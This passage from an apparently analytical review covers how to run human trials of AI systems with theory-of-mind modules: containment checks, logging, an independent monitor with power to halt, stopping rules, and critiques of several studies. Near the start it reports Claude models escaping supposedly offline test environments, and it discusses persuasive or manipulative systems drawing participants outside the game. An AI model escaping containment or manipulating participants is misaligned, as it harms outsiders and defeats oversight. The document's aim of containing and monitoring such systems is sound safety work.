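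The team then has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems from test environments that the company had wrongly believed were offline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that targeted real people and organisations using internet access the institute had deliberately granted them. Those were hacking tests, and a system playing for points has far less reason to look for a way out, but checking takes little effort. Before each stage, someone who did not build the environment can replace the system with an ordinary program that tries to open a web page, send an email and install software, and confirm that every attempt fails.

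The participant is the one connection to the outside world that has to stay open. A persuasive system could ask them to visit a website, pass on a message or continue the conversation elsewhere. The team should block links, phone numbers and account names in both directions, and tell participants beforehand never to do anything outside the game that the system asks for.

The log should contain every message, private note, move and attempted action, along with the exact version of the system. If another model rewrites the messages to even out their tone, the log should also include the original wording, since the rewriting might remove a threat. The system must not be able to alter the log.

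A monitor with no stake in the result should read these records, during the sessions where possible, and be able to stop the trial without asking the team. Unlike the analyst, who works with shuffled labels, the monitor needs to know which version each person is talking to, because a problem in one version may not show up in the total across versions.

If the treated model proves manipulative, the team has to decide what to release. Sabour and colleagues published the prompts for their manipulative agents. They argued that science depends on openness, and that the sophisticated prompts did little more damage than giving an agent a hidden aim, which anyone can do. The second argument may not hold for a fine-tuned model, because the added weights are a small file that is easy to copy and may contain an ability that prompting would not produce. The team can test this by comparing the treated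 model with an untreated one told to manipulate. If the treated model is clearly better at manipulation, the team should publish the results and the measures but share the weights only with researchers who can keep them secure.

### When to stop

A single serious event should pause the trial until the monitor has judged whether the system caused it. If the system tries to reach someone outside the conversation, it should go back to being tested with simulated partners.

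Milder problems happen in any large group, so they need a rule based on how many occur. A small probiotic trial, *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers*, used such a rule. A panel estimated how often healthy people normally get a fever or other symptoms, and the researchers planned to halt for a safety review if the data showed with 95 per cent confidence that the risk had more than doubled. Thirty people over 56 days gave 1,680 person-days of observation. Sepsis normally occurs on about 2 person-days in 10,000, so the researchers expected a third of a case and set the limit at three cases. They reported to an independent safety board after every ten participants.

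Suppose a pilot shows that 2 per cent of people feel upset after talking to the control system. If the treated system upsets people at the same rate, the team would expect six such reports in 300 sessions. Pausing the trial at 11 reports would catch a doubling of the rate about 66 per cent of the time, and the count would reach 11 only 4 per cent of the time if the rate had not changed. Checking the count repeatedly adds some false alarms, but a pause delays the trial by only a few days. Waiting until the team was 95 per cent confident that the rate had more than doubled would take 19 reports. If the rate had exactly doubled, the trial would reach 19 only about 3 per cent of the time, which is far too lenient for an experiment that offers participants no medical benefit.

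The monitor should not rely only on counts of manipulative messages. In the DeepMind study, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies about public policy when it was instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and choices by about the same amount.

### What 300 clean sessions mean

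Suppose 300 sessions pass without a serious event. If the true rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this exact formula for any number of patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use a simpler version, dividing 3 by the number of cases, which gives 1 per cent here.

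| Sessions without a serious event | Highest rate still plausible | Serious events this would mean in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But a company that released the system to the public after 300 sessions without a serious event could not rule out a thousand such events in the first 100,000 conversations. Doctors testing a medicine likewise need to study 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000 (BMJ, 2017). The condition for field use therefore requires 3,000 people. If one serious event occurs and the monitor lets the trial continue, the team needs about 4,700 people in total to support the same limit. After no events in one group, three in another group of the same size would be quite possible (Iwasaki and Yoshida,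 2005), so three events in the next 300 sessions would not prove that the system had become more dangerous.

Even the 1 per cent figure can be too low. If 60 people had five sessions each and the danger depends mostly on the person, the team has effectively observed only 60 cases, and the limit is about 5 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many people they studied for how long. If the monitor notices only half of all serious events, the 1 per cent limit doubles to 2 per cent.

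### The welfare of the system

Adding a self-model to a system might harm the system itself. On Graziano's theory, a machine with a good enough attention schema would be conscious in much the same sense as people are. But in the podcast interview that PRISM summarises, he says that current language models almost certainly lack genuine emotions, because they have no autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and other bodily responses. He follows William James, who held that people feel sad because they cry and not the other way round. If Graziano is right, a language model with an attention schema might be aware of losing a game without minding. He thinks the lack of emotions changes the moral question but does not remove it, and he still considers conscious AI probably safer than a "zombie" without experience.

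Anil Seth, whose essay on the mythology of conscious AI came up earlier, disagrees. He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, so he would not expect a self-model in software to produce any. But he argues that nobody should try to create conscious AI, because success could cause new suffering on a large scale. He also worries about machines that only seem conscious, because people may care about them at the expense of those who can suffer.

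A language model trained on human writing can talk about its feelings with or without an attention schema, so its statements are poor evidence of whether it has any. The team can still take easy precautions, which are to avoid treatments designed to imitate pain, run no more copies than the statistics require, and store the trained weights securely instead of deleting them. None of these precautions should limit the monitor's power to switch the system off.

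Participants' beliefs about the system's experiences matter whether or not they are correct. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with relationship-seeking AI raised people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single session had no detectable effect. Someone who thinks the system can suffer may cooperate to spare its feelings, and may feel guilty about leaving the trial. The team should therefore ask about this belief when it asks who people think receives the system's earnings, and should not let the system plead with anyone who wants to stop.

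## What experiments with people have found

People have cooked, talked, bargained and played the prisoner's dilemma with AI systems that had some social or empathy mechanisms. None of these trials had all the controls of the invented one. They also test different things, depending on whether the person and the system had the same goal.

### Games with a shared goal

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) ran an early test, *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, before language models could converse well. Their agents planned their moves optimally, and some also used Bayesian inference to work out their partner's intentions. In a cooperative game with joint goals, teams did better when the agent had this theory of mind, including when its partner was human. Like other games with a shared goal, this one could not test whether the agent had any concern for its partner.

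*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with a language model. A person and an agent running on GPT-4o mini shared a ring-shaped kitchen based on Overcooked and served burgers under a time limit. Each burger earned the team 15 to 25 points, a missed or wrong order lost it 10, and beef left too long in the pan caught fire. Every participant played three games with an agent that had a theory-of-mind module and three with one that lacked it. They knew only that there were two types of agent in different colours.

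Each game lasted 500 time steps. Every 75 steps, the module read the record of the game and wrote down what the person seemed to prefer and plan, and the agent used these notes to choose its actions and messages. The researchers also randomly assigned people to four groups that differed in who could send messages. They recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. The table gives the average of each person's best score with each agent.

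| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Across all 68 people, the module lowered the best score by an average of 0.2 points, a negligible amount. Even if each person's two scores were unrelated, the standard error of this average would be only about 4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

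The module had seemed to help more when the agent played with an artificial partner. In ten games with each version, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as conclusive evidence that the module improves performance, but the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The module may never have helped much, or it may have helped with a partner that followed fixed rules but not with people, who adapt.

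People nevertheless agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also felt that they understood the agent slightly better. When the researchers asked how they judged this, most people mentioned the agent's actions, such as whether it did jobs that they were not already doing. With the module, the agent's share of the key steps in making burgers rose by 2 percentage points. Someone chopping lettuce may well feel understood when the agent fetches the bread, even if the burger takes just as long to make.

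The module also gave the agent an extra round of reasoning about the game. The experiment had no control agent that wrote equally long notes about the kitchen, which might have made the same impression. Feeling understood did no harm here because the person and the agent shared a score. In a negotiation, it could lead people to trust a system without good reason.

Messaging seems to have hurt team performance. Teams did best when neither side could send messages and worst when both could. Nearly everyone who could write to the agent sent fewer than one message per game on average, and participants said that clicking the message buttons distracted them from cooking. A task that leaves people time to talk would therefore be a better test of whether theory of mind improves conversation.

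### Advice and emotional support

Gong and colleagues tested theory of mind in ordinary requests for help. They tried two prompts and supervised fine-tuning on both GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and also used reinforcement learning on Llama. Seven of their nine tasks had a definite goal: physics, moral reasoning, coding, document editing and three levels of mathematics. The other two were conversations about mental health and emotional support. Simulated users took part in all nine tasks, while 100 people tried the systems only on emotional problems.

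The table shows how each method changed the scores with simulated users. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points and cover mathematics, physics and moral reasoning together. The empathy and ethics columns each give two changes, one for the mental health conversations and one for the emotional support conversations. Average empathy and ethics scores were between 5.5 and 7.5.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Empathy | Ethics |
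|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Foresee and Reflect | +0.25 | +0.33, +0.19 | +0.18, +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, perspective-taking | −0.55 | +0.39, +0.16 | +0.04, +0.09 |
| GPT-4o, supervised fine-tuning | +0.13 | +0.04, +0.14 | +0.23, +0.14 |
| Llama, Foresee and Reflect | −0.40 | +0.10, +0.06 | −0.13, +0.14 |
| Llama, perspective-taking | −1.53 | +0.20, +0.16 | −0.05, +0.16 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | −1.76 | +0.01, +0.02 | −0.27, −0.16 |
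| Llama, reinforcement learning | −0.57 | +0.10, +0.09 | −0.35, −0.40 |

No method reliably improved performance on the tasks with a definite goal. No change in overall accuracy, or in coding or editing, was statistically significant. Among 35 comparisons by subject, one was significant, a fall of 6.55 points in physics for Llama after supervised fine-tuning. Each comparison had a 5 per cent risk of a false positive in each direction, so about three or four of the 35 should have looked significant by chance if nothing had any effect. The fall in physics is therefore weak evidence of harm.

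The type of training may explain the lack of improvement. The fine-tuned models had learned from stories about who knows where an object is, which has little to do with guessing what a user wants from a computer program. Zeng and colleagues did find gains in coding with an assistant that learned to predict a simulated user's reply to its drafts.

Empathy scores rose more consistently. Perspective-taking raised GPT-4o's scores about as much as Foresee and Reflect did, although only the Foresee and Reflect prompt includes a request for a supportive tone, so that request may not explain the gain. The perspective-taking prompt does include an instruction to fit the language to the user. Without a placebo prompt of the same length, it is unclear how much of the gain came from inferring the user's state of mind and how much from writing more carefully.

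Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning lowered Llama's ethics scores by as much as 0.40 points. But supervised fine-tuning on the same stories raised GPT-4o's ethics scores, so theory-of-mind training does not always lower them. A small model may lose more of what it learned earlier than a large one when developers train it on anything new. Fine-tuning Llama on stories without questions about minds would test this.

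In the study with people, half the participants compared versions of GPT-4o and half compared versions of Llama. Each person picked one of six problems, such as a break-up, trouble sleeping or pressure at university, and talked about it for three rounds. In each round, they ranked anonymous replies, one from each version, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

The rankings were close to random. If the four GPT-4o versions were equally good, each would have an average rank of 2.5. The actual averages ranged from 2.43 for perspective-taking to 2.56 for supervised fine-tuning, with the untreated model at 2.53. For Llama, where an average of 3 would be neutral, they ranged from 2.88 for perspective-taking to 3.09 for the untreated model. Kendall's *W*, which measures how much people agree on a ranking from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.0152 for GPT-4o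 (*p* = 0.52) and 0.00394 for Llama (*p* = 0.94).

Gong and colleagues calculated that they had enough people to detect a *W* of 0.10, which they describe as weak agreement. With four versions, that would mean, for example, that one version beat each of the others 70 per cent of the time, which is a larger effect than "weak" suggests. If the best version won only 60 per cent of the time, *W* would be 0.024, and a study of 50 people would have about a one in three chance of detecting it. The results therefore rule out a strong common preference but not a modest one.

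Similar average ranks also don't show that people found the replies alike, because the averages would come out even if half the participants strongly preferred one version and half strongly preferred the other. Some participants wanted sympathy before advice, while others found sympathetic replies too long and preferred a list of things to do. Several thought it was "overkill" for a model to recommend professional help or a crisis line because they had said they felt down. Having each person rank replies to several unrelated problems would show whether individuals' preferences are consistent.

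Another limitation of the ranking procedure is that every version continued from the reply that had just won, so each was answering in a conversation that the others had helped to shape. A version that gradually comes to understand someone better would have had little chance to show it.

### Bargaining and withheld information

In the experiments so far, the system lost nothing by helping the person. Cohen and colleagues set up five situations in which the two sides' goals partly conflicted. In two of them, the AI was a hiring manager negotiating salary and starting date with a job candidate. In another, it was a shop assistant whose goal was to sell expensive laptops, and the customer wanted to know whether a cheaper one would do. The last two involved an official source that might play down travel restrictions and a personal assistant that might hide how little its client had in common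 with a possible business contact.

The two job negotiations differ in what theory of mind could achieve. In the high-stakes version, the other side lost a point for every point one side gained, so in any deal they reached, understanding the candidate could only help the manager take a larger share. In the low-stakes version, the manager cared three times as much about the date as the candidate did. Suppose they were about to agree on 110,000 dollars and 1 June, which gives the manager 3,000 points and the candidate 3,800. A manager who realised that the candidate cared little about the date could instead offer 115,000 dollars for a start on 1 August, which would give the manager 3,900 points and the candidate 4,500.

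Cohen and colleagues ran these situations with simulated users and then with 290 people. The table lists the notable effects of setting theory of mind high instead of low. The paper's names for the last two situations are "public image" and "emotion", but they are swapped between its main text and its appendix.

| Situation | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer, high stakes | None | Moderate decreases outside the language model's ratings, especially in perspective-taking words |
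| Job offer, low stakes | None | More acknowledging language, but lower user ratings for truthfulness and for reaching their goals |
| Laptop sale | No comparable gain | Moderate increases in ratings by both users and a language model |
| Public image | Higher ratings for theory of mind from a language model, and more empathic language | None reported |
| Emotion | Higher ratings for theory of mind from a language model | Lower user ratings, including for truthfulness and for reaching their goals |

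The simulations mostly confirmed that a system told to show theory of mind appeared to another language model to have it. People's reactions were mixed, but more often negative than positive. In the low-stakes negotiation, where theory of mind could help both sides most, people felt they had done worse.

They may have been right, if the system used its understanding to bargain harder. But transparency was high in both the high and low theory-of-mind versions, so the system sometimes showed people its private reasoning. With high theory of mind, that reasoning probably included more about the person. People may have disliked reading a machine's guesses about them, however it used those guesses. Hiding the reasoning in both versions would remove this explanation.

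The groups were also very small. The sample size plan described earlier implies that only 8 of the 58 participants in each situation interacted with the version with low theory of mind, so a few unusual conversations could reverse the direction of an effect. The researchers searched for causal links among many measures using a program that doesn't test individual links for statistical significance. They advise readers to compare the strength of effects instead of treating each one as established.

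Simulated users also differed from people in how much their personality mattered. In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the largest effects. Extraverted users made more deals when the stakes were high, and agreeable users won fewer points in both versions. With people, personality mattered less and the AI's traits, especially transparency, mattered more. However, the simulations were designed to contrast high and low agreeableness, while 265 of the 290 people scored high. In one situation only two participants scored low, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of agreeableness there. The size of the simulated sample is also unclear, because the paper reports 2,000 conversations but the design it describes would produce 1,000.

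In the laptop sale, showing simulated users the system's reasoning lowered the truthfulness score that a language model gave the conversation. With people, it raised that score but lowered the users' own ratings of how truthful the system was. Those lower ratings could be a good result, because a customer who sees a shop assistant weighing up whether to push the expensive model has reason to be suspicious, and may end up with more accurate beliefs than one who sees only the polite reply. Testing this would require asking users what they believed about the laptop as well as how truthful the system seemed.

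### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these trials and the only one in which people and language-model agents played a standard social dilemma. The participants were 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, with an average age of 20. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and both players sent two messages before choosing. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Students were paid for their points.

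Some students played with other students and the rest with GPT-4 agents. Half of all the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines, and the others knew only that they might be either. The cooperative agents were told to care about both players' payoffs, and the selfish agents only about their own. The fair agents were told to maximise their own payoff while valuing fairness and the other player's interests, though somewhat less than their own.

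These payoffs change an important prediction. If the person cooperates, cooperating costs the system only 10 points and gains the person 60. If the person defects, it costs the system 30 and gains the person 40. By the same reasoning as before, a system that thinks the person will cooperate with probability *p* should cooperate when its welfare weight satisfies

*λ* > (3 − 2*p*)/7

In the earlier game, a system with a weight of 0.3 cooperated only with people it thought less than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. In this game, it cooperates only with people it thinks more than 45 per cent likely to do so. A moderately considerate system that gets better at predicting what people will do would therefore exploit trusting people in the first game and cooperate with them in the second. Experiments that test theory of mind together with concern should use both sets of payoffs.

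Among students who knew what their partners were, those who met fair agents cooperated about as often as those who met other students, with a non-significant difference of 0.11 standard deviations. Compared with students who met other students, those who met cooperative agents cooperated less, by 0.52 standard deviations, and those who met selfish agents less still, by 0.97. The agents behaved as instructed, with the cooperative ones almost always cooperating, the fair ones usually cooperating and the selfish ones usually defecting.

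The data from Wang and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that fair agents overcame the machine penalty. With 144 students in each group, the difference of 0.11 standard deviations has a margin of error of about 0.23, so the true difference could be as large as a third of a standard deviation. The experiment was too small to rule out a penalty as small as the average one Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found in strategic games, which was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

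The fair agents also seem to have made up for the penalty instead of removing it, so a machine may have to behave better than a person to get the same treatment. Students rated the fair agents as much more trustworthy, cooperative and fair than each other, by about one standard deviation. They also expected other students to cooperate more with fair agents than with humans. Yet the students themselves did not cooperate more with fair agents, and after agreeing to cooperate, they generally broke their promises more often with agents than with other students.

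Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other students, even though they rated the agents almost half a standard deviation lower on capacity for experience, meaning the ability to feel.

### Why cooperative agents did worse

Surprisingly, agents that almost never defected got less cooperation from students than agents that sometimes did. The obvious explanation is that students learned over ten rounds that they could defect against cooperative agents without risk. Knowing that their partner was a machine cannot fully explain the result, because the pattern was similar among students who had not been told.

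Wang and colleagues emphasise that the fair agents occasionally broke promises. They fitted a curve relating how often people cooperated with agents to how often the agents broke promises. Its coefficients imply that cooperation peaks when agents break about 18 per cent of their promises. But the curve pools all three kinds of agent. Agents that never broke a promise were mostly cooperative ones, and those that broke a few were mostly fair ones, so the initial rise may only reflect the difference between these two groups. The curve does not show that a cooperative agent would win more cooperation by occasionally breaking promises.

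The messages could also be responsible, since each agent wrote its own and fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than any other kind of partner, including humans. Experimenters could separate the effects of messages and moves by combining the fair agents' messages with the cooperative agents' moves, and vice versa. If students still cooperated more after the fair agents' messages, the moves would not be the main reason.

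The study compared three instructions with one another and with human partners. It had no GPT-4 agent without a persona, so it does not show what an instruction to be fair adds to an ordinary system. It also does not measure the effect of adding theory of mind, because all three kinds of agent had the same instructions for reasoning.

The comparison between fair and cooperative agents also depends on whether success means getting people to cooperate with machines, which favors the fair agents, or leaving people better off, which might favor the cooperative ones. A student who cooperated got 70 points if their partner cooperated and 10 if it defected, while a student who defected got 80 or 40. Students therefore almost certainly earned more with the cooperative agents, even though they cooperated less with them. Under the earlier table of verdicts, the cooperative agents' result is ambiguous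 because people gained by defecting against a generous system.

The analysis treats students as independent, but the experiment ran in 16 sessions, two for each combination of partner and label, averaging 72 students each. Students in the same session may have influenced one another, for instance because the agents' prompts included the results of earlier rounds. Two sessions per group are too few to estimate the correlation within sessions reliably. If it were only 0.02, the 144 students in a group would provide about as much information as 60 independent students, and the margin of error around the result for fair agents would grow from 0.23 to 0.36 standard deviations.

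### The system's behaviour and people's reactions

The four trials with language models differ in whether helping cost the system anything and in what the researchers recorded.

| Trial | Did helping cost the system anything? | What the system did | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No, the score was shared | Its share of the work | Feeling understood, and preference between agents |
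| Gong and colleagues | No | Quality of its answers to simulated users | Rankings of its replies |
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes | Deals, points and truthfulness | Ratings of the conversation |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Cooperation and broken promises | Cooperation, broken promises and ratings |

Only the last two trials could detect a change in the system's willingness to give something up. Cohen and colleagues varied theory of mind but had very few people in each group. Wang and colleagues had many more people but varied only the persona, and the agents' behaviour mainly showed that GPT-4 could follow the instruction. Their paper's title comes from a finding about how people reacted.

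The models were also more than two years old by October 2026. Wang and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the others used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which came out between May and July 2024. It is hard to guess how newer models would change the results, because a stronger model may already infer what users need, leaving less for a theory-of-mind prompt to add, but it may also make better use of the same prompt, as GPT-4o seems to have done compared with Llama.

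The same persona led to different behavior even in models of similar age. When Wang and colleagues had agents play one another, fair agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated less than those running on GPT-4 and broke their promises more often. If people react to what an agent does, a prompt that worked with GPT-4 could fail with another model. Anyone who wants to use the fair persona in a newer system should first measure how often that system keeps its promises, then repeat the experiment with people.
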